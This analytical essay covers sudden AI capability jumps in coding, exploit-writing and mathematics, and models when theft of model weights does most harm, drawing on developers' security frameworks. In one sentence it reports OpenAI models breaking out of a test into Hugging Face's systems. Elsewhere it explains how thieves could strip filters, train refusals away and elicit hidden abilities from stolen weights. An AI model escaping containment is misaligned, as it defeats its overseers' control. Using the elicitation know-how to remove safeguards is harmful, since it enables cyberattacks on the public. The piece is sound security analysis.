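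The usage data therefore support Willison's account, but they show a change that was spread over several months and continued long afterwards. By November 2026, 21% of a sample of 1,805 new public pull requests (proposed changes to a project) showed signs of an agent, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market*.

### Software exploits and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had such a model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding flaws in software from writing exploits, which turn a known flaw into a way to crash a program or take control of it. Anthropic had claimed large improvements in both skills.

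For exploits, Epoch combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On the earlier trend, models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026, so the jump cut the expected preparation time by more than half a year.

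This lead was hard to see at first. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several older benchmarks because their scores were close to the ceiling, and some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was no better than GPT-5.5. The gap became clear only when testers had harder benchmarks and the April version. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview could often write exploits that let an attacker run any code, which earlier models had rarely done.

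On AISI's simulated 32-step attack, the average number of steps completed rose from 16 with Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview, and the number of complete attacks rose from none in ten attempts to three. Taken alone, the rise in complete attacks could be luck. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had three successes between them, the second model would have all three about one time in ten. A few steps may also have been much harder than the rest. If every step were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, averages of 16 and 22 steps would correspond to success rates of about 22% and 46%, both higher than the observed rates of 0% and 30%.

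Later results leave little doubt that models had improved. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. A model can therefore improve markedly between versions with the same name. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens and found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might succeed more often. But setting off an alarm carried no penalty in these tests, so a real attacker would have to be more careful.

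AISI's forecasts were too cautious, even after it revised them. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes another sign of rapid progress, a notable jump with Opus 4.6 in February. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that Mythos fit the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, and that the real break was developers' renewed ability to train larger models. If so, outsiders who knew the trend but not Anthropic's training plans could have expected such a model without knowing when it would arrive.

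### Finding flaws

The evidence for a jump in AI's ability to find software flaws is much weaker. Together, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and much of the rise may have come from more searching. A ten-fold increase in searches could produce a spike even if the model had not improved.

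The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws, so their experience is closer to a controlled comparison. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. Epoch concludes that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main advantages of Mythos Preview were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. These advantages still save people time, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

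Tests on newly discovered software flaws suggest that benchmark scores can also mislead by understating progress. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, which uses older known flaws, and its successor, Astra, scored 100%. On flaws from the previous three months, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%, a seven-fold rise. Both models may have scored higher on the older flaws because they had seen them during training. The scoring may also differ, since ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, while OpenAI describes the newer results in terms of complete exploits.

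### FrontierMath and open problems

In mathematics, scores rose for a year before the most striking results. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems, 48 in its original version. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that by October, GPT-5 Pro had solved 13% in a single run, and 17% counting every problem it solved in either of two runs. By the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record of 38%. That September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1.

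The rise from 5% to 97.6% is a gain of 6.6 log-odds in 14 months. At that pace, scores rise from 10% to 90% in about nine months, roughly half the time the Remote Labor Index implies for freelance projects. The comparison is approximate because the last scores come from a revised set of problems. Most of those scores are consistent with a set of 41 problems. If that is the size of the set, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by four problems, so the final step was small. Most of the change came between the spring and late summer.

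OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, but this access doesn't seem to explain its models' progress. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of those it had access to.

Unlike a benchmark problem, an open problem has no known answer, so solving one adds to mathematics. When OpenAI launched Astra, it published two results on the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best proven bound on small gaps was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The model also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years. AI systems solved other, more famous open problems that autumn.

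Models began solving open problems well before they saturated the benchmark. GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38% on it, was the first model to solve one of the unsolved problems that Epoch collects, a question about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). A researcher needs only one correct proof and can discard every failed attempt, so a model can produce new mathematics while it still fails at most hard problems. The high scores of September were therefore a late signal, and the mediocre-looking scores of a few months earlier would have been a better warning.

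Few people seem to have expected results on this scale so soon. As late as August, Epoch AI had the impression that mathematicians saw AI's insights as the kind people regularly have. Many of the autumn's proofs might also rest on insights of that kind. Some problems may have stayed open because nobody had the time to try thousands of combinations of known ideas.

### The model, the agents and the checking

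Astra's results reflect better models, but AI systems for mathematics also use many agents at once and check their work. AgentWiki's *FrontierMath* reports that Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", which coordinates several agents, solved 48% of Tier 4, while its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 19% alone. This rough comparison shows a gain of 1.4 log-odds without a better model, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. The whole rise since July 2025 was almost five times as large, so better models probably account for most of it. Some of the rise also comes from more computing, because OpenAI reports the best score at any effort setting and newer models can make use of more computing.

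The hypergraph problem also shows how much the software around a model can matter. AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that three other models, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a different version of GPT-5.4, also solved it once they had a general-purpose harness.

More agents help a good model more than a weak one. Anthropic tested this on difficult information searches in which a lead model divided the work among helpers. Opus 4.5 scored 74.8% alone and 87.0% when it directed copies of Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. With copies of Sonnet 4.5 as helpers, Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.5% as the lead model and Opus 4.5 scored 85.4%. Research mathematics may be harder to divide neatly than a search, but it also requires someone to choose the parts and combine the results.

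The contribution of machine checking is the hardest to estimate, because none of these tests ran the same agents with and without a proof checker. People can sometimes check a proof themselves, as the mathematician who had contributed the hypergraph problem did with its solution, but they cannot read thousands of long proofs. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 independent attempts. With 100 attempts, it has a 1% chance of success. A model ten times as good, or ten times as many attempts, raises the chance to almost 10%, and both together raise it to 63%. Without an automatic checker, if people have time to read only 20 attempts, the chance is 2% even with the better model.

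The contributions of the model, the computers and the checker multiply, so none of them has a fixed share in the result. A better model helps far more when someone already has many computers and a reliable checker, and a modest improvement in the model can then look like a sudden breakthrough.

### Cases without a visible jump

Coding, hacking and mathematics are well documented because something striking happened in them. Suppose there are 100 kinds of work and 12 important AI releases a year, and each release has a one in 400 chance of transforming any given kind. On average, three kinds of work would change suddenly each year, and they would get most of the attention even though nothing sudden happened in the other 97. Three such cases therefore show that jumps can happen, but are almost no evidence of how common they are.

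Computer use scores have risen without such a change. The OSWorld score rose 22 points from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, more than three times the gain on SWE-bench Verified. Astra has since scored 72.6% on a newer version of the test. But in August 2026 Epoch was still waiting for computer use to attract ordinary users, who mostly stick to chat apps. Its polls also found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

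Scores can even jump without an obvious effect. On a simulation of technical support for telephone customers, Opus 4.1 scored 71.5% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.0%. That gain is larger than any coding gain in the table above, yet You and Bye linked the surge in revenue to coding agents. Real support lines have angry customers, incomplete records and old software, and a company may take years to change how it runs them.

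Claude Fable 5 let users do more but did not immediately dominate usage. Willison considers it the second turning point of the year because it could solve almost any problem given a clear goal and the right tools. In July it accounted for only 8% of spending on Anthropic's models, compared with 28% for the older Opus 4.8, according to billing data from the card company Ramp that Willison (2026) reproduced in August. Fable was expensive, and US export controls had kept it off the market until 1 July. So a model's abilities may have jumped even if usage has not visibly changed.

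The three cases also come from fields where results are unusually easy to check. Programmers can run their code, an exploit either works or doesn't, and software can verify a formal proof. This makes the cases poor guides to law, management or medicine. In health and biology, even the benchmark scores changed little from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. One general biology benchmark rose from 59.9% to 60.3%.

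Easy checking may not be essential, though. Willison's third turning point was the ability to design games that are fun to play, which no program can verify. In August, Fable 5 built Willison a game that looked good but played badly, and in a September talk Willison used such failures to reassure people that they still had a role. Soon afterwards, Opus 5.5 spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing another game, which Willison found went from boring to deeply entertaining. That judgment reflects one person's taste, but it also shows that an expert observer misjudged what would become possible within a few weeks.

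Such changes are hard to recognise while they are happening. By 24 November 2026, Willison had spent a few weeks using Claude Fable 5.2 to clear problems that had been unresolved for years, but still couldn't decide whether the model was another turning point or just an incremental improvement.

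## When a theft of model weights matters most

Willison could take weeks to judge whether a new model was a turning point, but its developer must decide how well to guard the weights before outsiders have tried it. If a model can cross a capability threshold suddenly, a theft may be most damaging before the developer's own tests show anything unusual.

### What a thief gains

Suppose a rival is eight months behind the leading developer, and the usefulness of both companies' models rises by one unit a month. If the rival steals the leader's newest weights, it gains eight units at once. Its own models then catch up with the stolen one, so the gain shrinks to four units after four months and to nothing after eight. The gain is the same whether the theft happens this year or next. With exponential growth, a later theft brings a larger absolute gain but the same proportional gain. If time horizons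 double every 3.6 months, an eight-month lead means a horizon 4.7 times as long.

The date of a theft matters much more if the harm comes from a single act that a model either can or cannot carry out. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits is a recent example that comes close to this. Suppose the leader first has a model with the capability in month T, and the rival, which is L months behind, would build one on its own in month T + L. A theft long before T gives the rival a model that is too weak, and a theft after T + L gives it nothing new. A theft in month s, between T and T + L, gives the rival the capability T + L − s months early.

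Stolen weights may also be dangerous shortly before T, because the thief may elicit more from them than the developer did. Let e be how many months before T this becomes possible. The next table illustrates this with T at month 12, L = 8 and e = 3. These numbers are not estimates for a real capability.

| Month of theft | 6 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady usefulness: months of progress gained | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
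| Threshold, no extra elicitation: months early | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Threshold, with elicitation: months early | 0 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

With elicitation, a theft matters if it happens between month 9 and month 20. A theft in month 14 gives the rival the capability six months early, and each month that defenders delay a theft within this window delays the rival's capability by a month. The worst time is month 9, when the developer's own tests still show its best model below the threshold.

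Thefts before the window can also help the rival a little. If the stolen model speeds up the rival's research by 25% for as long as it is better than the rival's own models, the rival makes eight months of progress in 6.4 months and crosses the threshold 1.6 months early.

### Elicitation after a theft

A thief with the weights can train the model further on a single task, connect it to specialised tools and run it for much longer than the developer's testers did. Snell and colleagues found that further training brings out some abilities in models that otherwise do no better than chance. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), other groups may put significantly more effort into elicitation than a developer puts into assessing risk, so risk assessments have to be conservative. Google makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect others to put much more effort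 than Google into speeding it up. If Google is right, e may be close to zero for automated research and larger for biology or hacking.

Stolen weights also come without most of the safeguards around a product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those refusals make ordinary misuse harder, but a thief can run the model without the product's filters and may be able to train the refusals away. A test used to decide how well to guard the weights should therefore measure what the model can do without safeguards.

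Elicitation can also fail, which may change the worst date for a theft. If weights stolen in month 9 have a 50% chance of ever crossing the threshold, the expected gain falls from 11 months to 5.5, less than the eight months gained from a theft in month 12. Month 9 is the worst date only if that chance is above 73%. Elicitation also takes time, and if it takes two months, a theft in month 9 brings the capability forward by nine months instead of 11.

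The rival could use the same elicitation methods on its own models. If its models would cross the threshold in month 20 without extra elicitation, they might cross it in month 17 with it. The window would then run from month 9 to month 17, so elicitation would move the window earlier without making it longer.

### Repeated thefts and scarce chips

A thief who can steal repeatedly doesn't have to guess when to steal. An intruder who enters the developer's network in month 5 and stays unnoticed can take each new model as it appears. Security that is ready by month 9 therefore has to remove existing intruders as well as keep new ones out. Even when models' usefulness rises steadily, the rival stays level with the leader for as long as the thefts continue.

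If a theft could happen at any time, protection matters most at the start of the window. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of success in each of the window's 11 months and keeps whatever it steals. It has a 43% chance of succeeding at some point and gets an average of 2.8 months of early access, counting the cases in which it fails. Perfect protection during only the first six months would cut that average to 0.7 months, while perfect protection during only the last six would cut it to 2.1, because a thief who succeeded earlier would already have the weights.

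The thief also needs computers to run the model. A few copies of it may be enough to write an exploit, but automating a research department takes many. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so large amounts of spare computing power may be hard to find. If the rival won't have enough chips for automated research until month 24, whichever model it uses, a theft in month 14 doesn't bring that research forward. It could still bring forward a cyberattack that needs only a few copies.

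Google gives another reason why weights alone may be worth less for research. It expects AI progress to speed up because of systems that combine models with a company's workflows, and a thief would have to rebuild those systems.

### Other sources of the same capability

Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If one of these crosses the threshold in month 16, everyone can get the capability then, so a theft in month 14 brings it forward by only two months. For a criminal group that cannot train its own models, a theft gains the time until such a release. Some dangerous uses no longer require a theft. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of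 roughly $1,000 each.

A second developer with weaker security also limits what the first developer's security can achieve. Suppose the second crosses the threshold in month 13, one month after the first, and elicitation can again reach it three months early. A thief shut out by the first developer could steal from the second in month 10, so perfect security at the first would delay the thief by only one month. This is why Google says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire field applies them.

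There may also be several thresholds. If models cross them in months 12, 18 and 26, with the same lead and the same scope for elicitation, the windows run from month 9 to 20, 15 to 26 and 23 to 34. Because each window lasts 11 months and the thresholds are less than 11 months apart, at least one window is open at any time from month 9 to month 34. A theft in month 16 brings the first capability forward by four months and the second by ten. A single date matters most only if one of the capabilities is much more dangerous than the others.

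### How long the lead is

Recent estimates of how far open-weight or Chinese models trail the best closed ones range from about two to ten months. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at around three months. In May 2026, it estimated that they had trailed by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its capabilities index. The gap is larger for hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI had found a lag of four to seven months.

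Estimates of how far a model lags behind the leaders tend to be longer when they rely on less familiar tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used nine benchmarks, including two it kept from developers, and found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of eight to ten months on private ones but only four to six on public ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, so the longer estimates may be better guides to what a rival can do.

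A single release can change how far ahead American AI appears to be. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a ranking of text models. But a high place in a general ranking is weak evidence of skill at hacking or research. By late November the outlook had reversed. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) put pressure on their developers.

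Most of these estimates compare released models, whereas a thief might take one that the developer hasn't released. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* notes that Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly higher on one general index than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which suggests a gap of about two months. But Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, and the post estimates that this alone makes the true gap about six months. The gap also depends on the index. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, lower than the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier.

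A lag also differs from a lead. A four-month lag means that closed models reached the open models' present level four months ago. The lead, L in the example, is the time the rival will need to reach the leader's present level, which may be longer. Eight points on Epoch's index is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A rival that progressed at that pace would need about twice as long as the lag suggests.

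In the example, a theft in month 14 brings the capability forward by two months if the lead is four months, because the window closes in month 16. If the lead is nine months, the window closes in month 21 and the same theft brings the capability forward by seven months.

A lead can also shrink without any theft of weights, if algorithmic insights leak. These are the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, and a later report by RAND, an American research organisation, covers them. A developer can keep weights in a few well-guarded places, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so they are far harder to contain. If leaked insights cut the lead from eight months to five, the rival crosses the threshold in month 17.

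### Security levels and what triggers them

Developers usually describe how well weights are protected using a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They grouped possible attackers by resources and skill, from opportunistic criminals to state operations, and estimated which kinds of attack each group could carry out. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, published a summary with the same title. According to that summary, the report describes 38 distinct kinds of attack and five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

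*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL1 as enough only against amateurs and SL3 as meant for more advanced criminal groups or insiders. SL5 is for a developer that is a state's priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines that level as protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, so even SL5 does not guarantee security.

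Anthropic, Google and OpenAI link the protection of model weights to capability thresholds, though in different ways. The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's framework and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| Developer | Capability | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard |
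| Anthropic | Replacing scarce experts in creating new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry |
| Anthropic | Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Research into stronger security; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry |
| Google | Enough help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation to cause severe harm | SL2 with extra measures, called 2+ |
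| Google | AI progress substantially faster because of the model | SL3 |
| Google | Fully automating any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |
| OpenAI | "High" capability | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability | Safeguards during development as well |

According to the changelog for Anthropic's policy, the ASL-3 security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but recommends only security level 2+, which is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. It argues that automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage, so the benefits of stronger security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation. It does consider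 stronger security worthwhile for models that can automate research, because a thief with enough computers could use one to develop much more powerful models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. In the 2026 version, Anthropic promises less and separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Its reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

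### When the test comes after the crossing

Stronger protection takes time to build, so a developer that waits for a test result before starting may finish too late. If building it takes b months, work has to start in month T − e − b for the protection to be ready when the window opens. With b = 6 in the example, that is month 3, nine months before the model crosses the threshold. If the developer instead starts when a test shows the crossing, and the result comes one month after the crossing, protection is ready in month 19, a month before the window closes. If the result comes three months after the crossing, protection is ready in month 21, a month after the window closes.

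OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly such a result can arrive. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in hacking. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI began adding stricter controls, including stronger protection and encryption for weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

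OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of these workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused great cost and delay. It had begun that work after a separate incident in which other OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had therefore acted more than three weeks before it was sure, but the model already existed when it acted. The posts mostly describe how OpenAI isolated its research systems, so they are weak evidence about how long it takes to protect weights better.

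Protection against the strongest attackers may take much longer. Anthropic's plan for automated research includes "moonshot" projects that look for unconventional ways to reach unprecedented levels of security. A developer that still has to research its defences cannot put them in place a few weeks after a test.

Developers use several kinds of margin to get earlier warning. Google sets alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may test more often or move these thresholds if progress is too fast for its safety buffer, but the framework doesn't state the buffer's length in months. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the higher standard of level 2+ but notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

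Anthropic once had a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Its current policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These deadlines are for publication, not for stronger security. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

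Anthropic's current policy includes an example in which effective computing, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, grows ninefold a year. At that pace, the old buffer of a sixfold increase would last almost ten months, slightly longer than the nine months needed in the example above. If progress doubled in speed, so that effective computing grew 81-fold a year, the buffer would last less than five months. Snell and colleagues could in some cases predict an ability across a fourfold increase in computing, which would take less than eight months at the ninefold pace.

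When capabilities jump ahead of trend, developers also have less time to protect their weights than they planned for. A developer that had scheduled this work using the trend in exploit-writing before Mythos Preview would have finished about seven months late.

Some thresholds are also hard to date even afterwards. Under one of Anthropic's definitions, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if AI capabilities progress at twice their earlier rate and research automation could plausibly explain much of the change. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has recently sped up by a factor of about 1.3 to 3, so the company could be on either side of the threshold. A rate of progress takes months to measure, so the evidence tends to come late. Anthropic had already written in February that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective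 judgement than it would like.

A developer that isn't ready can delay its own model instead. In the example, a six-month delay moves the leader's crossing from month 12 to month 18 and the start of the window from month 9 to month 15. But the rival still crosses on its own in month 20, so the leader's head start shrinks from eight months to two. Delaying works better if rivals delay too, which helps explain why Anthropic no longer commits to delaying alone.

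### Whether to secure early

One position is that developers should build strong security well before they seem to need it, because they recognize late that a model has reached a threshold. When RAND's report was new, Nevo told VentureBeat that the biggest concern was future models, not current ones (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). Anthropic followed this approach in 2025. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need ASL-3 protections, but the company prepared them because later models might. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says it applies security measures before models reach specific critical levels.

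OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders an advantage before offensive abilities become widely available. If defenders need six months with a new model to repair the most important systems, a theft in month 9 is especially bad because the attacker could start using the model before defenders have it. By month 18, many of those repairs would be finished.

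People who argue for securing model weights early sometimes treat emergent abilities as proof that dangerous capabilities will appear without warning. The metric-artifact critique weakens that argument, since a gradual metric may show progress while an all-or-nothing score stays at zero. But it also supports starting early when developers rely on pass-or-fail tests, because those can miss the approach to a threshold. The case for starting early requires only that building security takes longer than the warning lasts, whether or not anything changes suddenly inside the model.

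The opposing view is that protection should grow with measured capability, because strict controls slow research. If a dangerous capability is still years away, early controls slow the developer for years with little benefit. Suppose strong security slows a developer's progress by 10%. After two years, the developer would be about 2.4 months behind where it would have been. If its rivals did not slow down too, it would lose almost a third of an eight-month lead to protect the rest. Google makes the general argument when it weighs higher security levels against their harm to innovation, though it does not quantify that harm.

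This approach depends on tests that give enough notice, which is more plausible if progress is smooth. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024, when it judged the risk from its uncertain buffer to be minimal because capabilities were then improving more smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The critique supports this reasoning only in part. It gives developers a reason to track gradual measures, such as steps completed in a simulated attack, alongside full successes. It does not show which score corresponds to a dangerous capability, or how much more capability a thief could elicit.

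Others may doubt that any single date matters, since open-weight models could soon provide the same capability, insights can leak even if weights do not, and overlapping windows can make every month important. The critique of sudden jumps as illusions adds little support for this doubt, because it does not show that the harm from an attack rises gradually. The argument from overlapping windows is stronger and does not depend on any claim about metrics. But it is a poor reason to relax security, since a developer that faces one threshold after another needs strong security all the time.
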